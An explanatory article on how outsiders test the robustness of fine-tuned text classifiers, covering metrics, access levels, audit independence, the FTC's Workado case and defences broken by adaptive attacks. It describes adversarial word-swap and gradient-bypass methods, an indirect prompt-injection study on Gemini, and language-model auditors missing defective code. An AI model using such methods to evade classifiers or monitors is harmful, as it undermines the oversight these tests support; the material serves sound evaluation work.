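# Independent black-box testing of the robustness of fine-tuned text classifiers

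## What is tested, who tests it and what they can see

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or human and machine prose. Developers often build one by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on labelled examples. A classifier is robust, loosely speaking, if its answers stay correct when texts change in ways that should not affect them. In independent black-box testing, people who had no part in building or selling the classifier check its robustness from outside by sending it texts and counting its mistakes.

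Websites use such classifiers to filter spam and toxic posts. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, gives the example of a bank that wants a classifier to check its chatbot's replies for anything resembling financial advice before a customer reads them. Film reviews are a simpler case, and most of what follows uses one invented review, "One of the best films she has made", whose correct label is positive.

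### From pretrained model to label

BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained language models, neural networks trained to predict hidden words in a large body of text from the words around them. They turn a text into vectors (lists of numbers) that reflect its words and their context, but they have not yet been trained to sort texts into categories.

Fine-tuning supplies them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, follow a typical recipe. They take the single vector in which BERT condenses the whole text and add a small layer that converts it into one number per category, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

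$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_c$ is the logit for category $c$. If the film sentence gets a logit of 2 for positive and −1 for negative, its positive score is about 0.95. During training, a loss function penalises low scores for the correct label, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty. Wang and colleagues go through the training data four times.

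A rule then turns the scores into a label. Usually it picks the category with the highest score, which with two categories means a threshold of 0.5, but whoever runs the classifier can choose a different rule. Detectors of machine-written text, for instance, often use a threshold that wrongly flags only a small share of human texts. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports how many machine-written texts a fine-tuned RoBERTa detects when that share is 1%. At a threshold of 0.98, the film sentence above would be labelled negative even though the weights and the score are the same, so the threshold is part of what a tester is testing.

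Scores can mislead when read as probabilities of being right. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* pooled 10,000 texts from ten subject areas held out of training. The detector did worse on this unfamiliar material, yet it gave 99.4% of the texts a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95.

### What it means to be robust

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier returns for a text $x$, $y$ for the correct label, and $S(x)$ for the set of allowed versions of $x$, including $x$ itself. The classifier is robust at $x$ if

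$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, build $S(x)$ by giving each word a list of permitted substitutes. Their examples of swaps that can mislead a sentiment classifier include replacing "best" with "better", "films" with "movies" and "made" with "delivered". The invented sentence contains "best", "films" and "made", and each can stay or change, so $S(x)$ has $2^3 = 8$ members, from the original to "One of the better movies she has delivered." A classifier is robust at this sentence only if it gets all eight right.

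Eight versions are easy to check, but real reviews are longer. Jia and colleagues count a median of $10^{31}$ allowed versions per review in the IMDB collection of film reviews. Nobody can send them all to a classifier, so researchers use "robust" for two different findings. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) calls a classifier empirically robust at a text if it stays correct on the altered versions that some attack produced, and certifiably robust if a proof shows that it stays correct on every member of $S(x)$.

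*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) calls a classifier stable on a text if no allowed change to the text alters its answer, and robust if that answer is also correct. For example, a program that labels every review positive is stable on all reviews but robust only on those that are actually positive.

All of this depends on what goes into $S(x)$. A perturbation here is a change that should leave the correct label as it was, so $S(x)$ excludes a version that replaces "best" with "worst" and thereby changes the correct label. Within that limit, the tester can choose whether to allow only synonyms or typing errors as well, and whether to change one word or twenty. A larger $S(x)$ can only make the condition harder to meet.

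Published figures vary accordingly. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) ran four attack methods against a BERT classifier fine-tuned on film reviews. Success rates ranged from 41.3% for BAE to 93.5% for their own SP-Attack, which changed a single word each time. The methods also differ in how they search and what they know about the classifier, so the gap is not all due to $S(x)$. Neither number alone measures the classifier's robustness, so a robustness figure needs to be reported with its set of allowed changes and its search method.

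### Deliberate changes, accidents and unfamiliar texts

Wang and colleagues separate resilience to unintentional variation, such as real-world noise, from resilience to changes that an adversary crafts to cause an error. Typing "flims" for "films" by accident is noise. If someone instead tries synonym after synonym until the classifier labels a positive review negative, the result is an adversarial example, which is a perturbed text, found by deliberate search, that the classifier gets wrong although it got the original right. The same text could arise either way, but testers measure the classifier's performance on typical changes when they study accidents, and on the worst change a search can find when they study attacks.

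*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tests how robust classifiers that moderate harmful content are to accidental changes in wording. It rewords one sentence of each text, either by machine translation through German or by asking GPT-3.5-Turbo for a paraphrase, and compares the classifier's average output before and after. It does not search for rewordings that make the classifier fail. Because it compares averages, flips in opposite directions can cancel out.

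Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the texts a classifier is trained on and the texts it is used on. For example, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) trains a sentiment classifier on film reviews, then tests it on 1,583 other film reviews and on 4,750 social media posts with different topics, styles and lengths. The posts are not altered versions of the reviews, so they belong to no $S(x)$, and the definition of robustness at a text does not cover them. The tester instead compares accuracy on the posts with accuracy on the test reviews.

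### Three measures

The test set has $n$ texts $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. Ideally it is held back, so that the developer has not seen the texts and cannot tune the classifier to them. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the classifier labels the unaltered text correctly and 0 if not. Let $a_i$ be 1 if a search finds a version in $S(x_i)$ that the classifier gets wrong, and 0 if the search ends without finding one.

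Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier gets right, the same quantity that *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) writes as CACC:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i$$

Robust accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier gets right both before and after the search:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i\,(1-a_i)$$

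Attack success rate looks only at the texts that the classifier got right to begin with, and gives the share of them that the search defeated:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,a_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy multiplied by (1 − attack success rate), so readers can quickly check any report that includes all three. The results of Wang and colleagues pass this check. Their plain fine-tuned BERT had a clean accuracy of 92.09% on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and three standard attacks reduced that accuracy as follows.

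| Attack | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (swaps important words for similar ones) | 6.32% | 93.14% | 87 |
| TextBugger (alters characters as well as words) | 30.37% | 67.02% | 41 |
| PWWS (swaps words by their effect on the score) | 13.78% | 85.03% | 128 |

The last column counts calls to the classifier. Each call takes time and may cost money, so testers usually have a query budget, the maximum number of calls allowed in total or per text. A search that stops early finds fewer failures, so a low success rate on a small budget is weaker evidence of robustness than the same rate on a large one. All three measures are also estimated from a sample and have a margin of error.

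Authors do not use these names consistently. Wang and colleagues call robust accuracy "accuracy under attack". In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026), "robust accuracy" means the F1 score on altered texts, which reflects both missed and false labels. Xu and colleagues describe attack success rate as a percentage of labelled sentences, without saying whether the classifier labelled them correctly before the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 film reviews correctly and a search finds successful attacks on 690 of those. The attack success rate is 75% by the formula above, but 69% as a share of all 1,000 reviews. Robust accuracy is 23% either way.

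### What the analyst can see

A company that hosts a classifier normally offers it through an endpoint, a network address where customers send texts and receive answers. Anyone who can do only this has black-box access and cannot see the weights, the gradients (how the output responds to small changes in the weights) or the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that most outside evaluators of the leading general-purpose AI systems get only black-box access.

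With hard-label access, the analyst sees only the category the classifier chooses. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an investigator in this position, who gets no confidence scores, probabilities or logits. The analyst can still compute clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate, which need only labels, but searching for successful attacks is much harder. If replacing "best" with "better" lowers the film sentence's positive score from 0.95 to 0.60, the endpoint returns "positive" both times, and the analyst cannot tell that the swap brought the sentence close to the threshold.

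With score access, the endpoint also returns a confidence for each category, so the analyst can see that drop, keep the swap and build on it. The analyst can also test which words matter by deleting each one in turn and measuring how far the score falls. This takes one query per word, or about 215 for an IMDB review of average length, according to Ghosh and Rusert (2024) in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*. They call this access black-box, but note that some earlier work calls it "grey-box" because the attacker sees probabilities. Readers should therefore check whether a "black-box attack" used scores.

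Access to the weights, or white-box access, allows methods that no number of queries can reproduce exactly. Xu and colleagues use gradients to estimate which single-word swaps are likely to flip a label before they try any of them. This saves considerable work, since a 30-word sentence and a 30,000-word vocabulary give 900,000 possible swaps. Access to the weights also makes certification possible. Jia and colleagues compute, layer by layer, upper and lower limits on the values that a network can take across all of $S(x)$. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case within those limits, the network is robust at $x$, and there is no need to list the $10^{31}$ versions. They did this for smaller and simpler networks than BERT.

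### Who does the testing

Four roles recur in this kind of testing. The developer trains or fine-tunes the classifier. The claimant publishes a claim about its performance, and may be the developer or only a seller. The deployer uses it on real texts. The analyst tests it and had no part in building or selling it. Each role is held by a different party if, for example, a start-up fine-tunes BERT on film reviews, a software vendor advertises the result as 92% accurate, a cinema chain uses it to sort customer comments, and a university group tests it. Often, though, one company is the developer, claimant and deployer.

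Research on AI audits also classifies evaluations by the evaluator's relationship to the organisation being evaluated. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) defines first-party audits as those conducted by internal teams, second-party audits as those conducted by contractors, and third-party audits as those conducted by people with no contractual relationship to the audit's target. Amazon conducted a first-party audit when it internally reviewed a hiring algorithm, which it abandoned after finding that the algorithm discriminated against women. The news organisation ProPublica conducted a third-party audit when it analysed a commercial score for predicting reoffending. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) place the three types on a spectrum of independence.

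The line between second-party and third-party testing can be disputed. The candidate-screening company pymetrics had academic researchers examine its code and test its system, and marketed the result as a third-party audit. Other researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

Product testing has older definitions of first-, second- and third-party work that differ from those used in AI. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, a consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing first-party work. A second-party evaluator has a user's interest in the product, as a prospective buyer or a consumer organisation does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. If the cinema chain tested the classifier before signing anything, its test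 would be second-party under the standard but third-party in the AI sense, because there would be no contract yet.

A third-party evaluator is not necessarily independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. In practice, the evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests and have the institutional backing to continue over time. A university group with no contract and full freedom to publish would still fail these practical conditions if the vendor could close its account halfway through the test.

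## Why a robustness figure from an interested party is weak evidence

A vendor that would rather not face an outside test can run its own and advertise the result. Every number in the advertisement may be true, and a buyer may still learn very little from it. A favourable figure is worth more as evidence the likelier the seller was to publish it with a robust classifier than with a fragile one:

$$\text{strength of evidence} = \frac{P(\text{figure published} \mid \text{classifier robust})}{P(\text{figure published} \mid \text{classifier fragile})}$$

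When this ratio is close to 1, even a high figure should hardly change a buyer's mind. A party is interested, here, if it gains from a high figure, whether through sales, funding or an accepted paper. If that party also chooses the test texts, the attacks and when to stop testing, it can bring the ratio close to 1 without lying, and quite possibly without noticing.

### How an honest test can mislead

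Suppose a developer collects 10,000 film reviews from one website, trains a classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. All the reviews share the site's vocabulary, usual length and rating habits, so accuracy on the test reviews may be a poor guide to how the classifier will handle customer comments at a cinema chain. If some users posted the same review twice, copies can also end up in both the training and test data, which raises the accuracy figure if the classifier has memorised them.

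The choice of attacks can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose a developer adds copies of each film review to the training data, with words swapped using a fixed list of synonyms. The classifier learns that replacing "best" with "better" does not make a review negative. The developer then attacks it with swaps from the same list, and few succeed. Someone who uses a different list, or who misspells a word such as "films", may succeed far more often. The developer has not run what researchers call an adaptive attack, which is one designed against the particular defence under test.

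The choice of attack greatly affects measured robustness, even among standard attacks. Wang and colleagues attacked a plain BERT whose robust accuracy was nearly five times as high under TextBugger as under TextFooler. A developer who ran only TextBugger could truthfully report the higher figure.

Tuning a classifier to a test is hard to spot from outside. A developer runs the test, looks at the failures, changes the training data and runs the test again. After twenty rounds the classifier passes, but this mostly shows that the developer fixed those particular failures. Choosing which version to keep by its test score can have the same effect, even if nobody trains on the test texts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how their organisation, Forum AI, evaluates AI systems on subjects such as news. They publish their standards and validation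 method but keep the test sets private, because vendors could otherwise optimise for the test questions.

A developer can also run several tests and publish the best result. Suppose a robust classifier passes a certain kind of test nine times in ten and a fragile one passes once in ten. A single pass then has a strength of 9, and a buyer who began at even odds should be 90% confident that the classifier is robust. If the developer ran five such tests and would have published any pass, a fragile classifier had a $1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%$ chance of producing at least one, assuming that the tests err independently, and a robust classifier was almost certain to produce one. The strength then falls to about 2.4 and the buyer's confidence should fall to 71%, but the advertisement is the same in both cases.

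Reporting only the best result from several attacks is worse than reporting only a lucky run. A text withstands a set of attacks only if none of them defeats it, so robust accuracy against the whole set cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack. For the BERT model above, that limit is 6.32%, its accuracy under TextFooler. Publishing only the 30.37% accuracy under TextBugger would hide this.

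Finally, a claim can go beyond what the test showed, even when nobody alters a number. A test on reviews from one website supports a claim such as "labels 92% of this site's reviews correctly". Shortening that to "92% accurate" leaves out the site and the kind of text. Calling the classifier "robust" overstates the result further if the seller tried three attacks and the buyer understands the word to cover any attack.

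### The Workado case

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising, settled a case about a claim of this sort. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector of machine-written text, mainly to marketers and other people who write for a living. For about a year from September 2023, it offered unlimited use for $49 a month. Workado advertised on its website that the detector could tell human from AI text with 98.3% accuracy, including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also told customers that it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

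The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Workado took a publicly available RoBERTa classifier that two students in Norway had fine-tuned for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They had used no blog posts or Wikipedia entries for this model, and no text from Bard, Claude or GPT-4.

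*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (2023), posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes the work of the students, Nicolai Sivesind and Andreas Winje. They fine-tuned twelve detectors, including a RoBERTa detector for academic text that they trained on 20,000 abstracts. It was 98.2% accurate on texts of the same kind, nearly the figure Workado advertised.

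They also tested the model on non-academic texts and posted the results. According to the FTC, the model's best accuracy on a mix of these human and AI texts was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI texts. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain-language writing, so these results best matched their use. The FTC alleges that Workado ran no test of its own under those conditions and relied solely on the academic result.

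This failure occurred under distribution shift, without anyone crafting an adversarial example. The test texts resembled the training texts, but the claim extended to kinds of writing and AI systems that the test had not covered.

The model's developers were students who had no part in Workado's business and had published the figures that undercut its advertisement. Goodman and Metrey of the law firm Hudson Cook imply that a developer exaggerated its own results in the title of their summary, *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims* (2025). The FTC's allegation is against Workado, which used the flattering result and left out the rest. Whether a source has an interest in the figure therefore matters more than whether it trained the model. The students had nothing obvious to gain from posting a 53.2% detection rate, which makes that number easier to believe.

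The 53.2% figure has also changed meaning as it has been repeated. It is a detection rate, the share of AI texts that the model identified as AI. Accuracy also counts the human texts that the model correctly identified as human. But in its April 2025 news release, the FTC described 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content and compared the product to a coin toss. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) also uses the word "accuracy", but only for AI-written text from outside academia, where it means the same as the detection rate.

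The difference between a detection rate and overall accuracy is large here. Suppose that the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, which the complaint does not specify. Accuracy is then the average of the two shares, and the model must have got

$$2 \times 74.5\% - 53.2\% = 95.8\%$$

of the human texts right. A coin toss would wrongly flag half of all human texts, whereas this model would flag about 4%. On these assumptions it missed nearly half of the AI writing but seldom accused a human writer. A marketer checking whether copy will pass as human and a student afraid of a false accusation would care about different halves of that result.

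All of this comes from allegations that the parties settled by consent. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. Workado admitted only the facts needed to establish jurisdiction and otherwise neither admitted nor denied the charges. After a public comment period, the commissioners voted 3–0 to approve the final order, which the FTC issued on 21 August 2025.

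Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado may make claims about how well its products detect AI content only if the claims are not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for them. That means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts. Workado must email its subscribers about the settlement and file a compliance report after one year and then every year for three more years. The order runs for 20 years and requires no payment, but each later violation could cost up to $53,088.

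The record-keeping terms read almost like a list of the ways in which a self-chosen test can mislead. Workado must keep:

- its test data and protocols, with the reasons for its choice of methods and metrics
- documents on how it avoided overlap between training and test data
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's expected use
- its statistical analyses, including preliminary ones
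- any test or complaint in its possession that contradicts or qualifies a claim

The FTC can ask for these records, but the order does not require Workado to publish them. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to also require independent testing of Workado's tools. The commission declined, replying that evidence for a claim can include independent testing but that the order already dealt adequately with the alleged conduct. Workado may therefore keep testing its own product, provided the tests are good enough.

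### Defences that outside researchers overturned

The Workado figures were easy to find. The case is harder when developers attack their own classifier in good faith and find that it withstands the attacks. Research on image classifiers has a long record of such findings, because many researchers proposed defences (changes meant to make a classifier robust) and others then tried to break them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper had argued, but not proved, that its defence withstood attackers with full access to the network.

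An attacker with that access usually uses gradients. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the attacker can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's loss, shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat. Seven of the nine defences made this calculation useless by inserting a step without a usable gradient, adding randomness, or making the computation so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. The standard attacks failed, so the defences looked robust even though adversarial examples still existed.

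Athalye and colleagues found ways around each obstacle. For example, some defences first cleaned up the image with a step that had no usable slope. The researchers kept this step when running the classifier, but treated it as if it returned the image unchanged when calculating which way to alter the image. This gave a good enough direction because the cleaned image closely resembled the original. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while staying within the distortion limits set in the original papers. Four of the seven had an accuracy of 0% under attack when tested without any additional protection.

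A tester with only black-box access can find signs that a vendor's white-box attack was too weak. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack should succeed at least as often. If a vendor reports high robustness to a white-box attack but a simple query attack succeeds more often, the vendor's attack has probably stalled.

Some self-reported claims have survived outside testing. Madry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples generated during training, a method known as adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced the network's accuracy to 47% on a standard set of small images, which was consistent with the original claim. Madry and colleagues had run all of the checks for stalled attacks themselves. A commercial vendor's claim also held up when researchers at the University of Chicago compared detectors of machine-written text.

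In response to the criticism, more researchers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks. The share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. That year Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of them for image classifiers, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They got past every one, reducing accuracy to substantially below what its developers had reported.

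Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. Some of the original teams had reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had used an attack that maximised a quantity that did not track misclassification, so even a perfect search could have failed. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those the teams had tried. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to all thirteen teams. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

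Thirteen out of thirteen is not a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that illustrated different ideas. They did not drop any defence after seeing the results, though. Nor can the record separate motive from difficulty. The authors had a reason to want their defences to hold, but they may also have lacked the skill or patience to break them. For someone reading a robustness figure, the effect is the same. On a given set of test texts, and as long as the search stays within the allowed changes,

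$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy after any search}.$$

When a search misses an adversarial example, the text is counted as robust, so a better search can only lower the robustness figure. The developer's figure is therefore an upper bound, and how far it exceeds the true value depends on how hard the developer tried to lower it. Athalye and colleagues point to the same imbalance, since the author of a defence must show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does.

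Research from 2025 mostly shows the same pattern. Adaptive attacks defeated most of the published language-model defences surveyed in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) and many of the object-detector defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), though a few held up well.

### Outsiders' interests, insiders' knowledge and competence

Researchers who attack classifiers also have a career interest in the result, since a high attack success rate makes for a better paper. This can inflate the published rates. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) combined human judgements with a probability calculation for four attacks on BERT, and estimated that between 96% and 99% of the adversarial examples did not preserve the meaning of the original. If a search flips the label on 90 texts and 96% of the altered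 versions have changed meaning, only about four of the 90 are genuine failures. The real number could be higher, since a search that stops at the first flip may miss a valid example further on, but the published rate would not show this.

Organisations that offer independent evaluation also have a stake. Goldfarb and colleagues write that "Companies cannot credibly grade their own homework", and their organisation builds the kind of outside evaluation they recommend. Their argument may well be right, but it should not be given extra weight as if it came from a neutral party.

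Outsiders can be as biased as vendors, often in the opposite direction, but a failure they report is easy to check. An analyst who reports that "One of the better movies she has delivered" flips the label to negative can publish the sentence. Anyone with access can send it to the classifier, and any reader can judge whether it is still positive. A developer who reports finding no such sentence has nothing comparable to show. This advantage comes from the kind of finding, though, so an outsider who declares a classifier robust after a weak search gives no better evidence than the vendor would.

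Developers know their system best and can use that knowledge to find its faults. They have the weights and the training data, they know which parts they had to patch, and they can run millions of trials without paying for queries. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers attacked the company's own model, Gemini 2.0, with instructions hidden in material the model was processing. They tried three attacks on eight defences, first in their original form and then adapted to each defence. The adapted attack did at least as well as the original in 16 of the 24 combinations, and the researchers concluded that a defence that resisted the original attacks would not necessarily resist the adapted ones.

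An unfavourable result like this one is strong evidence because the developer had reason to prefer a different answer. The same holds for the Norwegian students' figures. Developers can also share their knowledge with outside testers. Tramèr and colleagues used the source code of all thirteen defences, which the developers had released or supplied on request, to work out where each might fail. An analyst who gets only an endpoint lacks this help and may miss faults that the developer could find quickly. That is a reason to combine the two kinds of testing, but it does not make a favourable figure from the developer alone any stronger.

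Someone close to the work may also overlook its errors even when trying to find them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from a study of CrossAudit, a system in which one company's language model checks the work of another company's model. The auditors were models with no financial stake, checking short Python programs, so the results apply only loosely to people testing text classifiers.

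Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 programming problems. Of these solutions, 110 passed the tests that the model had seen but failed a hidden set. Dong had two other models read these defective programs, along with 150 programs that passed both sets. One was an OpenAI model, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger Anthropic model than Haiku. Each read every program eight times without seeing the hidden tests, and a program counted as flagged if any reading raised an objection serious enough to block it. The OpenAI model flagged 33 of the 110 defective programs, and Sonnet flagged 4.

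Taken alone, that looks like strong support for outside auditors. But the Anthropic model was more reluctant to block anything, and it flagged 3.3% of the correct programs against the OpenAI model's 16.0%. When Dong counted every objection, including those that the models had marked as merely advisory, the order reversed:

| What counts as a flag | Auditor | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
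|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking objections only | OpenAI model | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Blocking objections only | Anthropic model | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any objection | OpenAI model | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Any objection | Anthropic model | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Under the looser rule, both models flagged defective programs at just under 1.8 times the rate for correct ones. The models may differ mainly in how readily they call a fault serious, much as two classifiers with similar scores can differ in their thresholds. But Dong added the looser rule after the fact, and the study does not establish why the models' objections differ.

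The eight readings also affected the two models differently. The software ran the Anthropic model at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly identical each time, so extra readings added little. The OpenAI model's answers varied, so each new reading could produce an objection that earlier ones had not. On a single reading, the gap was 10.1 percentage points instead of 26.4. Dong leaves open whether auditors from the same vendor catch fewer errors in general, and these numbers are not enough to tell.

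An independent tester can still run a weak test. Betts (2026), in *The AI Detection False Economy*, describes writing an article without any AI and submitting it to several commercial detectors. One rated it 100% AI, another 78% and another 42%. He did not help build the detectors, and if he wrote the article as he says, the 100% rating is wrong. But he tested only one text. If a detector wrongly flags one human text out of one, a standard 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 2.5% to 100%, a range that includes both usable and worthless detectors. Even that interval assumes he would have published the article if every detector had called it human.

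## How the work is divided between developer and analyst

An outside test can be as misleading as the developer's own, so a sound arrangement restricts both the analyst and the developer. The developer should not be able to influence the test or suppress the result, and the analyst should not be able to decide what the test was meant to measure after seeing the classifier's outputs.

Suppose a vendor advertises its film-review classifier as "92% accurate and robust", and a cinema chain wants someone to check this before buying the classifier. The vendor is both developer and claimant. If the two roles belonged to different parties, the claimant would be responsible for the claim and the developer for technical facts.

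Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose rules for licensed bodies that would evaluate AI systems independently of the companies behind them. The rules are meant for AI systems of all kinds, and many of the institutions they describe do not exist yet. But most of the rules for a single evaluation can still be applied to a text classifier.

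### Before the first query

The cinema chain first writes down the claim in a form that a test could contradict, because "robust" is too vague. The claim might be that version 3 of the classifier, queried through its public endpoint in March, correctly labels at least 70% of English film reviews of up to 300 words, even after a search using at most 500 calls per review has swapped up to three words for synonyms. The vendor may see this wording and object if it misrepresents the advertisement. The vendor should not be able to change the wording after the test, because it could then turn a failure on customer comments into a pass by limiting the claim to professional reviews. The chain would also be unfair if it tested a far stronger claim than the vendor made and announced that the classifier had failed.

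The chain then chooses the analyst, say a university group. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company challenge the choice if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but would not let it pick its own evaluator. A vendor that picked its own could approach several groups and hire the one with the weakest attacks. Analysts can also have conflicts of interest, for example if they are building a rival classifier.

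Next, the analyst opens an ordinary customer account or agrees on access with the vendor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling four matters before a review starts: access rights, security and the handling of information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. Otherwise a developer could restrict access once the reviewers find something worrying. The paper is about outside reviewers of the most advanced AI systems, but its advice on access agreements applies more generally. A vendor that grants access will know that a test is coming, but it does not need to know which account will send the texts or when. If it knew, it could give the analyst a different model from the one its customers use.

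The analyst now writes and dates a test plan. It sets out the number and source of the texts, the allowed changes, the attacks, the query budget, the main measure and the rule for stopping. It also covers routine details such as what to do when a call times out. The vendor may see the general method and correct factual mistakes, such as a wrong limit on text length. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record the plan before testing and to document and justify every later change.

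Without a dated plan, an analyst can find weaknesses that are only luck. Suppose the analyst compares 20 kinds of film review, and each has a 5% chance of looking unusually bad by accident. If the kinds are independent, the chance that at least one looks bad is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

If the plan names a single kind in advance, the chance stays at 5%.

An analyst can prove that the plan existed by a certain date, without revealing its contents, by publishing its hash on that date. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one letter changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same hash.

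The analyst also collects and labels the test texts and publishes a hash of the file containing them. The vendor may know that the file contains, say, 1,000 English film reviews from the past year, but should not see the reviews, because it could train the classifier on them. However, every query to a hosted endpoint reveals a test text to whoever runs the endpoint, so the analyst should keep the run short and not reuse the texts.

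### From the first query to publication

The analyst runs the test alone. The developer leaves the classifier unchanged and answers factual questions in writing. For example, the analyst needs to know if the endpoint ignores everything after the first 200 words, because swapping later words cannot change the classification. The developer should not advise on which attacks it considers realistic, because that would steer the analyst's search. The analyst may follow up unexpected results, but Kalkar and colleagues ask evaluators to report these exploratory findings separately from the planned tests.

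When the run ends, the analyst freezes the results by storing every text sent, every answer, the times and the calculations, and publishing a hash of the archive. The vendor should not learn any results before then. If it saw early figures, it could complain that the service had been unstable and ask for a rerun, and it would probably do so only when the figures were bad.

The vendor then receives the draft report and the failed texts, and has a fixed period, such as three weeks, to reply. The cinema chain receives them on the same day, so the vendor cannot delay bad news by disputing it. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies fix the problem, dispute the findings with reasons, or both. A separate expert panel would hear technical disputes, and any unresolved disagreement would stay visible in the record. A university group is unlikely to have such a panel, but it can ask an outside researcher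 to review the disputed texts.

Finally, the analyst publishes the report on the date set in advance, with the vendor's reply attached, even if the vendor disagrees. If the vendor closed the account after 300 of the 1,000 reviews, the report should give the result for those 300 and state that the rest went untested. Kalkar and colleagues treat "insufficient evidence" as a legitimate outcome, because a company could otherwise avoid failing by withholding what the evaluator needs.

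### Correcting errors in frozen results

Freezing the results does not make them right. In the earlier example of 1,000 film reviews, the classifier labelled 920 correctly and a search defeated 690 of those, for a robust accuracy of 23%. Suppose the vendor objects that 60 of the 690 altered reviews have lost their original meaning. Two readers who do not know how the classifier labelled them agree with the vendor about 40. The analyst leaves the archive as it was and adds a dated correction that lists the 40 reviews. Robust accuracy becomes

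$$\frac{230 + 40}{1000} = 27\%,$$

and the report gives both figures with the reason for the change. Even 27% may be too high, because the search stopped early on those 40 reviews.

If some test reviews carry the wrong label, a few of the classifier's "correct" answers are probably wrong as well, and the vendor has no reason to point these out. Correcting only what the vendor disputes therefore tends to raise the figure. The readers should apply the same rule to all the texts or, if that is too much work, to a random sample of the undisputed ones.

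If the vendor repairs the classifier, the repaired version needs its own test on fresh texts, and the old figure applies only to version 3. Kalkar and colleagues would also check whether the repair broke anything that worked before.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models existed. They use the term "verification and validation" for checking that software meets its specification and suits its users. The 2004 edition of standard 1012 from IEEE, an engineering association, divides the independence of this work into three parts (IEEE, 2005). IEEE has since issued newer editions, most recently the 2024 edition (IEEE, 2025), but the older definitions are still a useful checklist.

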